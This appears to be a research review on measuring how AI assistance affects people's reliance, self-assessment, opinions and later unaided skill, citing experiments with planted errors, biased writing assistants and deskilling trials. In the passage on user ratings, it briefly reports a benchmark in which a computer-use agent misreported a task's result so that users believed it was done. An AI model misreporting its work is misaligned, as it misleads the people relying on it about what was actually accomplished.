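Asking for the final answer immediately after the first avoids most of this. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces was more happy or more sad, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. But as in ChatBench, answering first may itself change how people use the AI.

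### Telling good adoption from bad

A high weight of advice doesn't necessarily indicate bias. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is 0.5. If the person is instead typically off by 15 points and the AI by five, the best weight on the AI is 15² ÷ (15² + 5²) = 0.9, and a weight of 0.5 would mean the person was relying on the AI too little.

An average weight can also hide whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who gives every suggestion a weight of 0.5 has the same average as someone who gives 0.9 to good suggestions and 0.1 to an equal number of bad ones.

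Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the aim as relying on correct advice and turning down incorrect advice. Suppose two editors each get 100 suggestions from an AI, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Good adoption (editor A: 64, editor B: 76) | Underreliance (A: 16, B: 4) |
| Wrong advice | Overreliance (A: 16, B: 4) | Good rejection (A: 4, B: 16) |

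Both editors accept 80 suggestions, so their acceptance rates alone would not show any difference between them. However, editor A accepts right and wrong suggestions at the same rate and handles 68 correctly, while editor B handles 92 correctly.

The table doesn't show whether the AI changed anyone's mind, since a person who accepts right advice may have had the right answer already. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 10 used a view of reliance, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that takes the person's first answer into account. It leads to two measures:

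- when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often the person switched to the right answer
- when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often the person kept the right answer

Doctors in the kidney trial, for example, scored 48% on the first measure. Researchers should report both measures, because someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Neither measure shows how confident people are in the wrong answers they accept.

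People should also have the option of not answering, because a study that forces everyone to answer can't show whether AI advice makes them less likely to say they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when no money was at stake, people chose "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for accuracy raised the rate among people with advice to only 7%.

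### Planting errors

In ordinary work, nobody may know which AI suggestions are wrong, but researchers can run experiments with planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

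The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience seems to have offered some protection against wrong suggestions, and more experienced experts in the pathology study also relied less on the AI. But the mammogram figures don't include ratings made without a suggestion, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping people rather than wrong ones misleading them.

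Planted errors also work for writing, where no single text is correct but some suggestions are clearly bad. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had university students write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had designed four to be sound and four to be flawed. The flawed ones recommended:

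- a made-up or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- a wrong interpretation of possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal

The main comparison involved 129 students, who all accepted or rejected each suggestion. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to also write a brief reason for each decision. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

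| Suggestions accepted | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |

Writing a reason greatly reduced adoption of the flawed suggestions. Adoption of the sound ones rose slightly, though this could be due to chance. A general warning to distrust AI might have lowered both, so it was important to include sound suggestions in the test.

Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to make students less likely to accept all eight. In that group, 31% did so, about the same as the 32% in a third group who could accept everything with one choice. Among students who had to write reasons, 16% accepted all eight. The experiment can't show whether the lower rate came from the reasoning, the extra time, or the hint that some suggestions might be bad. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a group that has to write something equally long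 but unrelated to the suggestion's quality.

Some students rejected bad advice for the wrong reason. Of those who rejected the made-up theory, 14 questioned whether it was true, while 18 objected only that it contradicted their hypothesis or was irrelevant to it. Those 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their hypothesis. Tao and colleagues also didn't score the revised proposals, so the experiment doesn't show how much the better choices improved the work.

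Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, so 65% and 41% are not estimates of how often people accept bad advice in everyday use. If errors are rare, people may look for them less carefully. They may also be less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra work, as happened in an experiment with 2,784 people labelling data, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a planted-error test, rejecting a suggestion should therefore take as much effort as it does in the real tool.

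### Comparing the text with the suggestion

People often borrow from an AI's text without accepting or rejecting all of it. In those cases, researchers can measure how similar the final text is to the suggestion. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and do two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for an analytical task, and a list of key points with a proposed structure for a creative one.

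Two texts about the same story will have a lot in common even if neither writer saw the other's work. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the unaided texts with the suggestion, which their writers had not seen. The effect of seeing the suggestion is the assisted texts' similarity score minus the unaided texts' score.

| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Had not seen it | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
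| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Words and their grammatical roles | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

The shared-words score is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. If two texts use 200 different words between them and share 20, the score is 0.1. The meaning score uses embeddings and needs to be compared with a baseline. A similarity of 0.676 is not good evidence of heavy borrowing here, because people who had never seen the suggestion scored 0.642, and the difference could be due to chance.

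The other three differences were statistically significant, though only barely for shared words. Welzel and Vincent treat all the tests as exploratory. Most of the effect came from the analytical task, where people saw a complete answer. In the creative task, where they saw an outline, only tone became significantly more similar. Outlines may influence writers less than finished text does, but the two tasks also differed in other ways. An experiment could test this by giving both kinds of help for the same task.

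Similarity scores measure how much writers adopted the suggestions, but not whether they relied on them too much. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so borrowing from them may have improved the essays. A study could combine the two methods by planting a distinctive false claim about the story in the suggestions and counting how many essays repeat it.

In a conversation, the AI's text may also resemble the person's because the AI has repeated what the person just said, so Park and colleagues excluded such material from their scores.

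### When there is no right answer

Researchers can give people assistants that argue for opposite sides when the topic is a matter of opinion and suggestions can't be sorted into right and wrong. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others got suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

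Compared with people who wrote alone, those with the favourable assistant had about twice the odds of arguing in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

Convenience explains some of the effect on the posts, but probably not all of it. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved further toward the AI's view than those who took four to six minutes, but the slower writers still moved significantly. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the AI's text and took 11.5% entirely from the AI. A log of accepted text would not have shown the change in their survey answers.

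Later work found the same kind of shift on other topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved toward the positions in a biased assistant's suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, this happened even when people ignored the suggestions. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

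A change in a survey answer doesn't necessarily lead to a change in behaviour. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared donation decisions that people made after talking to an AI, after talking to another person or without advice. Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups, so researchers should measure the decision itself. The experiment tested ordinary advice rather than an assistant built to push one side, so it doesn't contradict the writing studies.

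## Checking what people believe about their work against its measured quality

People who work with an AI have to decide when to use it and how carefully to check its output. They often rely on their own sense of how the work is going, which can be badly wrong. For example, Becker and colleagues timed developers who felt faster with AI but were slower. A perception gap is the difference between what people believe about their AI-assisted work and what researchers measure.

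### How to measure a perception gap

Researchers can ask people to forecast their result before they start, to estimate it as soon as they finish, and to guess what they would have achieved without the AI. The answers should be in the same units as the score so that researchers can compare the two. They can check an answer to "How many of the 20 problems did you get right?" but not to "How well did you do?"

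The next step is to compare the forecast and the estimate with the joint score, and the guess with the human-alone score, ideally from people randomly assigned to work without AI. The same answers also show how much people think the AI helped:

believed gain = estimate with AI − guess without AI

Researchers can compare this with the augmentation they measured.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked all three questions in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with GPT-4o, which they had to consult at least once per problem. The human-alone score comes from an earlier study, in which 3,543 people solved the same problems without help.

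| Out of 20 problems | Belief | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of score with AI | 15.96 | 12.98 | +2.98 |
| Estimate afterwards | 16.50 | 12.98 | +3.52 |
| Guess at score without AI | 11.61 | 9.45 | +2.16 |
| Gain from AI | 4.89 | 3.53 | +1.36 |

People overestimated their scores by 3.5 points, which Fernandes and colleagues round to four. But they overestimated the AI's benefit by only 1.4 points, because they also overestimated how well they would have done alone. They guessed that the AI would solve 17.7 of the problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7.

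The second study promised people a bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and included its own group without AI:

| | Estimated score | Measured score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI (245 people) | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by almost the same amount. The first study found more overestimation with AI than without it, but the second is the better test because it recruited both groups together. The evidence therefore supports the claim that AI raises scores without making people better at judging them, but is much weaker for the claim that AI makes people worse at judging them.

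An average error can hide large individual ones, since one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. It also helps to ask how confident people are in each answer. When one right and one wrong answer by the same person were compared, the person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, while guessing would give 50%. People who said they had more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more in both studies, so a company shouldn't assume that these people are the best judges of whether a tool works.

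Asking people about their work can also change how they do it. In the essay study by Park and colleagues, 19% of writers said that the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. Researchers can check for this by not asking the questions of a random subset of participants.

### Errors about time and effort

People may judge one aspect of their work well and another badly, so speed, quality, their own share of the work and what they learned each need separate questions. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked mainly at time and effort. They used 24 simple tasks that each took less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a one-sentence review of a water bottle.

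The three experiments had 2,691 participants. In one, 600 people predicted how much time and mental effort tasks would take, both alone and with help. Another 1,001 did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with GPT-4o.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per task, alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| Seconds per task, with AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| **Seconds saved** | **55.7** | **7.5** |
| Mental effort alone (out of 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
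| Mental effort with AI (out of 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance, and on the easier half of the tasks people took 10 seconds longer with the AI. They predicted fairly accurately how long they would need alone, but expected the AI to take half as long as it did. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, and dealing with the answer took another 38 seconds.

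People made the opposite mistake about effort. They accurately predicted the effort of working with AI but overestimated the effort of working alone, so the AI made the tasks feel easier by less than they expected.

People also seemed to underestimate how often they would use AI. They said they would prefer to use it for 33% of the tasks, but another group, given the choice, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. These gaps may exaggerate the mistake, because saying what you would prefer is not quite the same as predicting what you will do. The second group also had a chatbot directly below the answer box, and a single prompt counted as using AI, even if the person was only curious or checking an answer.

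Most of the predictions and results came from different people, so they show that people's beliefs were wrong on average, but not how wrong any individual was. The tasks also left very little time for the AI to save, so the result may not apply to a job that takes all day.

A little experience with AI didn't correct the belief. In the third experiment, people who had done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. The people who had used AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. But two tasks isn't much practice, and the timer was hidden.

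### Errors about quality

The perception gap can be very large when the AI is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people were unlikely to have written about online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always did. Some stronger models often answered correctly, but they all failed on a question about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

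In one experiment, access to the AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of questions people got right fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question:

| | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 28% | 30 |
| With AI | 10% | 76 |
| Without AI, paid for accuracy | 33% | 38 |
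| With AI, paid for accuracy | 17% | 74 |

Without AI, people's confidence was close to their accuracy. With AI and no payment, their confidence was 66 points too high. Paying them 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one led them to consult the AI a little less and get more answers right, but they remained almost as confident.

Like other results based on planted errors, these figures don't show how often AI misleads people in everyday use. The experiments also didn't test how people would react to an AI that is usually right.

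### Errors about one's own share

To check what people believe about their own contribution, researchers need a record of who did what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas for solving various problems and then write a sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and sentences they had produced with AI.

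They did worst when they had used AI for only one of the two steps. When the idea had come from working with the AI but they had written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly remembering the idea's source were 95% lower than when they had done both steps alone. Someone who would be right 90% of the time about unaided work would then be right only 31% of the time. People also overestimated how accurately they remembered, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

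Someone who fills in a disclosure form a week after writing a report may unintentionally misstate what the AI contributed, for example by crediting it with one of their own ideas.

### Why people misjudge their work

Fluent output may be one reason people misjudge the quality of their work, and researchers have tested parts of this explanation. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. UC Irvine (2025) reports that people judged the AI's accuracy better when its answers included phrases expressing uncertainty. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people failed to distinguish fluent false text from true text.

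Those experiments are about trust in the AI's text. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) comes closer to people's views of their own work. Authors who edited scientific abstracts were more confident in their edits when an AI had written the original. This difference largely disappeared after the researchers accounted for how readable the authors found the abstract. That fits the fluency explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't vary readability separately.

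People may also pick up the AI's confidence. Koch describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Another possibility is that people mistake ease for speed. Yu and colleagues found that working with AI took less effort, and they suggest that mental load and enjoyment affect people's sense of time. They didn't test whether this caused the error. Researchers could test it directly by giving people tasks that take equally long but differ in effort, then asking how long each one took.

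People also rarely see what they would have produced without the AI, so they have to imagine it. They can go on believing that AI helps even after a task in which it did nothing. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI was helping them with word puzzles when there was no AI. These people expected to do better, and still held higher expectations after finishing the puzzles.

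Kosch and colleagues varied what people expected, not what they could compare, so their study doesn't show that the missing comparison causes the error. Researchers could test whether it does by showing a random half of an assistant's users their own scores without AI, then checking whether that half gave better estimates on later tasks than the other half.

Believing that AI helps may itself improve people's performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and responded faster with a fake AI, even when the researchers had told them to expect it to work badly. Part of a measured gain from a real AI could come from the same effect. A third group with a fake assistant would help separate this effect from the AI's actual help, but only for tools whose help is hard to see, since people would soon notice a fake chatbot.

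### What user ratings can and can't measure

Satisfaction surveys, thumbs-up buttons and votes between two assistants all record what users believe. These beliefs can still be useful for comparing groups if they are wrong by the same amount in each group. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, the two groups' estimates differed by 3.5 points and their real scores by 3.6, so the estimates alone would have measured the AI's benefit almost correctly. But users may rate one assistant higher than another for work that is no better if it writes more fluently or sounds more certain.

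In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated their satisfaction with 150 conversations in which AI agents worked on tasks for customers simulated by language models. The raters largely agreed with one another, but their ratings had almost no relation to whether the agent had completed the task. One conversation that the researchers had cut off halfway through the task scored zero for success and 4.6 out of 7 for satisfaction. However, the raters were reading about someone else's problem, and a real customer would eventually notice that a refund had not arrived.

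How often users accept suggestions can also be a misleading measure of how much a model helps them. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), both GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b reduced programmers' coding time compared with a smaller model, but programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions and only 5% of CodeLlama-34b's. A company that judged the two by acceptance rates could have dismissed CodeLlama-34b even though it saved time.

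When users' ratings disagree with test scores, the ratings may still be right. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found that differences in users' ratings of coding agents didn't always match differences in the agents' scores on seven benchmarks. The benchmarks may have missed something that mattered to the users. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, some simulated users were dissatisfied even though the agent had fully completed the original instruction. Others thought a task was done because the agent had misreported the result.

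Satisfaction is arguably also worth having in itself. If an assistant saves no time but leaves people less tired at the end of the day, they still benefit, and they are the best judges of that. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) gives this argument some support. When people used voice assistants for tasks with checkable steps, their satisfaction correlated at 0.87 with the share of steps completed, but it also depended on how the conversation went. One assistant completed 64% of the steps and scored 4.27 out of 6 for satisfaction, while another completed 61% and scored 4.43, so a buyer could reasonably prefer the second.

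It makes sense to ask users whether the work was tiring or frustrating and whether they would choose the assistant again, but their answers can't replace timing the work, having it reviewed blind or checking its facts. A single overall rating mixes the user's experience with the speed and quality of the work, and a company that optimises for that rating may end up with an assistant that is pleasant to use but often wrong.

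People sometimes underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. Those who had practised without AI beat their predictions by an average of 0.93 questions, and those who had practised with an ordinary AI assistant beat theirs by 0.53. Because the predictions were about their own scores, they don't show that people underestimated how much the AI had helped them.

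*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an experiment in which 249 people worked on logic questions with an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. A tutorial designed to correct the overestimates made their self-assessments more accurate. If a survey found that people like these had little enthusiasm for an assistant, that would be a poor reason to stop using it.

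## Testing what people can do once the AI is taken away

A student who writes a better essay with AI may have learned more than usual, less than usual or nothing at all. The joint score measures only the essay, so finding out what the student learned requires a test without the AI.

Testing people without AI can reveal two problems. Deskilling means that working with AI has made someone worse at a task they could already do. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses its title word for novices who never become good at the task. An expert who has deskilled should score lower than before. But a novice's score may rise even if AI is limiting how much they learn, so researchers have to compare novices who use AI with novices who learn without it.

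### How to run the test

A full test has four steps:

1. Everyone takes a baseline test without AI.
2. The researcher randomly assigns people to work with or without AI for a period.
3. Everyone takes an unaided test as soon as the period ends.
4. Everyone takes another unaided test days or months later.

A test given right after the AI is taken away may partly measure people's annoyance at losing it, while a delayed test shows what they can still do later. Both tests should include some unfamiliar kinds of problems to check whether people learned a method or only remember particular answers.

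Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, followed the first three steps with 124 people and a set of logic puzzles. In each puzzle, people used five clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI, then worked alone again. The AI could reveal the position of one object at a time, for a deduction of a fraction of a point.

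| Group | Rise in correct objects per minute between the unaided phases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1.95 |
| AI at the higher price | 1.66 |
| AI at the lower price | 1.32 |

All three groups got better with practice. People with cheap AI help improved about a third less than people with none, though the difference could be due to chance. Without the no-AI group, it would have looked as if the AI had helped people learn.

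Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final unaided performance from how they did in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who hadn't. An employer who judges trainees by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate what they can do alone.

### Trials with opposite results

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam scores were not detectably lower, though a small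 loss is still possible.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested software developers who were learning an unfamiliar Python library. The Next Web reports that there were 52 developers, most of them junior. According to Anthropic, where both researchers work, developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

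*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu and colleagues, reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants did fraction problems or reading comprehension questions for about ten minutes, with or without GPT-5. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

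| Unaided problems | Solved after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that check without knowing any arithmetic. This check and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the practice-problem check with a test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, but a gap of that size would still rarely arise by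 chance alone.

Part of the gap may reflect effort rather than ability. People could skip problems without penalty, and they earned the same however many they got right. Even if everyone could have solved the problems they skipped, the extra skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. Paying for right answers on the final problems would help show whether people were unwilling or unable to solve them. The researchers tested people only immediately after the AI was taken away, so the effect might have faded within an hour.

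Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Everyone could search the web, but only a random half could use AI. On an unaided test right afterwards, the students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. This was a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, though this smaller gain could be due to chance.

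Cheating may explain some of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted cheating cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating doesn't affect the delayed result.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of these studies used AI tutors adapted for teaching, so the average is weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

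### Why the results differ

One difference between the studies is how long each group worked. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time limit, and both groups used nearly all of it. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, people may use the AI to finish early. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent almost twice as long on one task as students with it. Straight after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI group. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

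Time can't be the whole explanation, since the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less with AI even though it saved them little time. The task may matter too, because an explanation of carbon capture contains what the student is supposed to learn, while the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to work it out.

The most common explanation is that people learn when they ask the AI to explain things but not when they ask it to do the work. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students who had the AI write for them handed in much better essays than students without AI, but did no better than them when writing unaided a week later. Students who used it for explanations still had higher test scores than the control group, though by then the difference could be due to chance. Only about six people, 9% of the AI users, relied on it purely to do the work.

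People chose how to use the AI in most of these comparisons, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with. The second fractions experiment shows how much this can matter:

| Group | People | Unaided problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI, mostly asked for answers | 189 | 65% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Had AI, said they didn't use it | 37 | 89% |
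| Never had AI | 277 | 77% |

People who ignored the AI did better than people who never had it. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have improved their skill, so these 37 people were probably already better at fractions or more determined. The groups scored similarly on a test before the experiment, but that test had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences. Differences in skill or determination may also explain the 11-point gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

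To show that the way people use AI matters, researchers have to randomly choose whom to steer toward a different kind of use. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that did so, for example by giving people written advice on how to use the AI or a tutor that withholds answers. In four, steering people away from having the AI do the work raised their later scores without AI by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference.

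*Designing Against Deskilling* adds an experiment in which people could still get full answers whenever they asked. Between fraction problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their skills. The message roughly halved the odds that they would ask for an answer, and those who saw it did better on the unaided test. Others earned ten points for a correct answer worked out with little or no help and one point if they had asked for the solution. This reward changed neither their behaviour nor their test results. The message also told people to think about whether they understood the method, so reducing requests for answers may not be the only way it helped.

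Experience can also affect what people learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with patent lawyers. The AI improved the documents that lawyers drafted with it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Juniors who had used AI were more likely to score either well or poorly than juniors who hadn't. Autor and colleagues suggest that the AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, which an average would not show.

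### Have experienced doctors lost skill?

These trials mostly test whether people learn. The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The study looked only at examinations that doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

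Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

But *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season, the mix of patients and longer-term trends as other possible causes of the fall in detection. The study had no comparison group of doctors who kept working without AI over the same months, so nobody can tell whether detection would have fallen anyway. After the AI was introduced, doctors did only some of their examinations without it, and Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether patients were randomly assigned to these. The paper also doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

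The rise in the share of male patients from 38% to 45% can't explain the drop in detection, because doctors find adenomas more often in men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients and still found a fall. But in a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

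In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) planned their comparison in advance. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
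|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, so Pedersen and colleagues found no sign of deskilling or of lasting improvement.

The study could have missed a moderate loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%. At the lower end, they would have lost five points, almost as much as the Polish doctors. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and the last phase came an average of 17 months after the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by the AI. Like the Polish study, this one had no group that worked without AI throughout.

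Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill could disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

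A stronger study would introduce the AI at randomly chosen hospitals and compare the change in unaided detection there with the change elsewhere. It should also measure how often doctors find the growths that matter most. A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), discusses a three-year Japanese study in which unaided detection improved. Overall detection was similar with and without AI, but doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without it. The letter suggests the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, which the usual detection rate would not show.

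### Why usage data can't answer the question

AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, far more than any trial could. But Fan argues that these records show what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it. Most of the people recorded are using skills they already have, while most learning experiments study people who are still acquiring skills. Fan calls this mismatch the stock–formation gap.

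In one large set of conversations, about 57% of use counted as collaboration and 43% as handing over the task. Those labels don't show who did the thinking. Someone counted as collaborating can click through an AI's hints without trying to solve anything, and someone who hands over the task can study the finished answer closely and find a mistake in it. Fan claims that existing usage data couldn't detect an erosion of skills across society if AI were causing one, but doesn't claim that this is happening.

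The effect of taking AI away is hard to measure from course grades. Fan studied 181 university students whose AI conversations and grades were both available. They scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they couldn't. But the exams also had different questions, higher stakes and less time, so the difference can't be attributed to AI.

Platforms that test their users regularly are more informative. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform, which found that students spent less time on the kinds of problem ChatGPT could solve after it came out. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have thought students were learning more.

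Yao studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website where nobody checks for AI use. Yao treated more first-time successes and fewer quick corrections as a sign of AI use. Among ordinary users, those who showed more of this pattern improved slightly less. Among recent entrants who had qualified for a contest that bans AI, a shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though that result could be due to chance. If both findings hold, similar practice records can belong to people who are learning and people who aren't. But Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, and some of these users may simply have become better programmers.

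Fan proposes asking students for permission to link their AI conversations to their results on unaided tests of the same topics, including delayed tests and unfamiliar problems. The AI would give answers to some randomly chosen students, and give others hints or comments on their own attempts. Fan recommends planning for effects of only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Even a simple two-group comparison needs almost 1,600 students per group to detect an effect of 0.1, and more if students in the same class tend to get similar results. The teachers who grade the students should not control the data.

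### Does it matter if the AI is always there?

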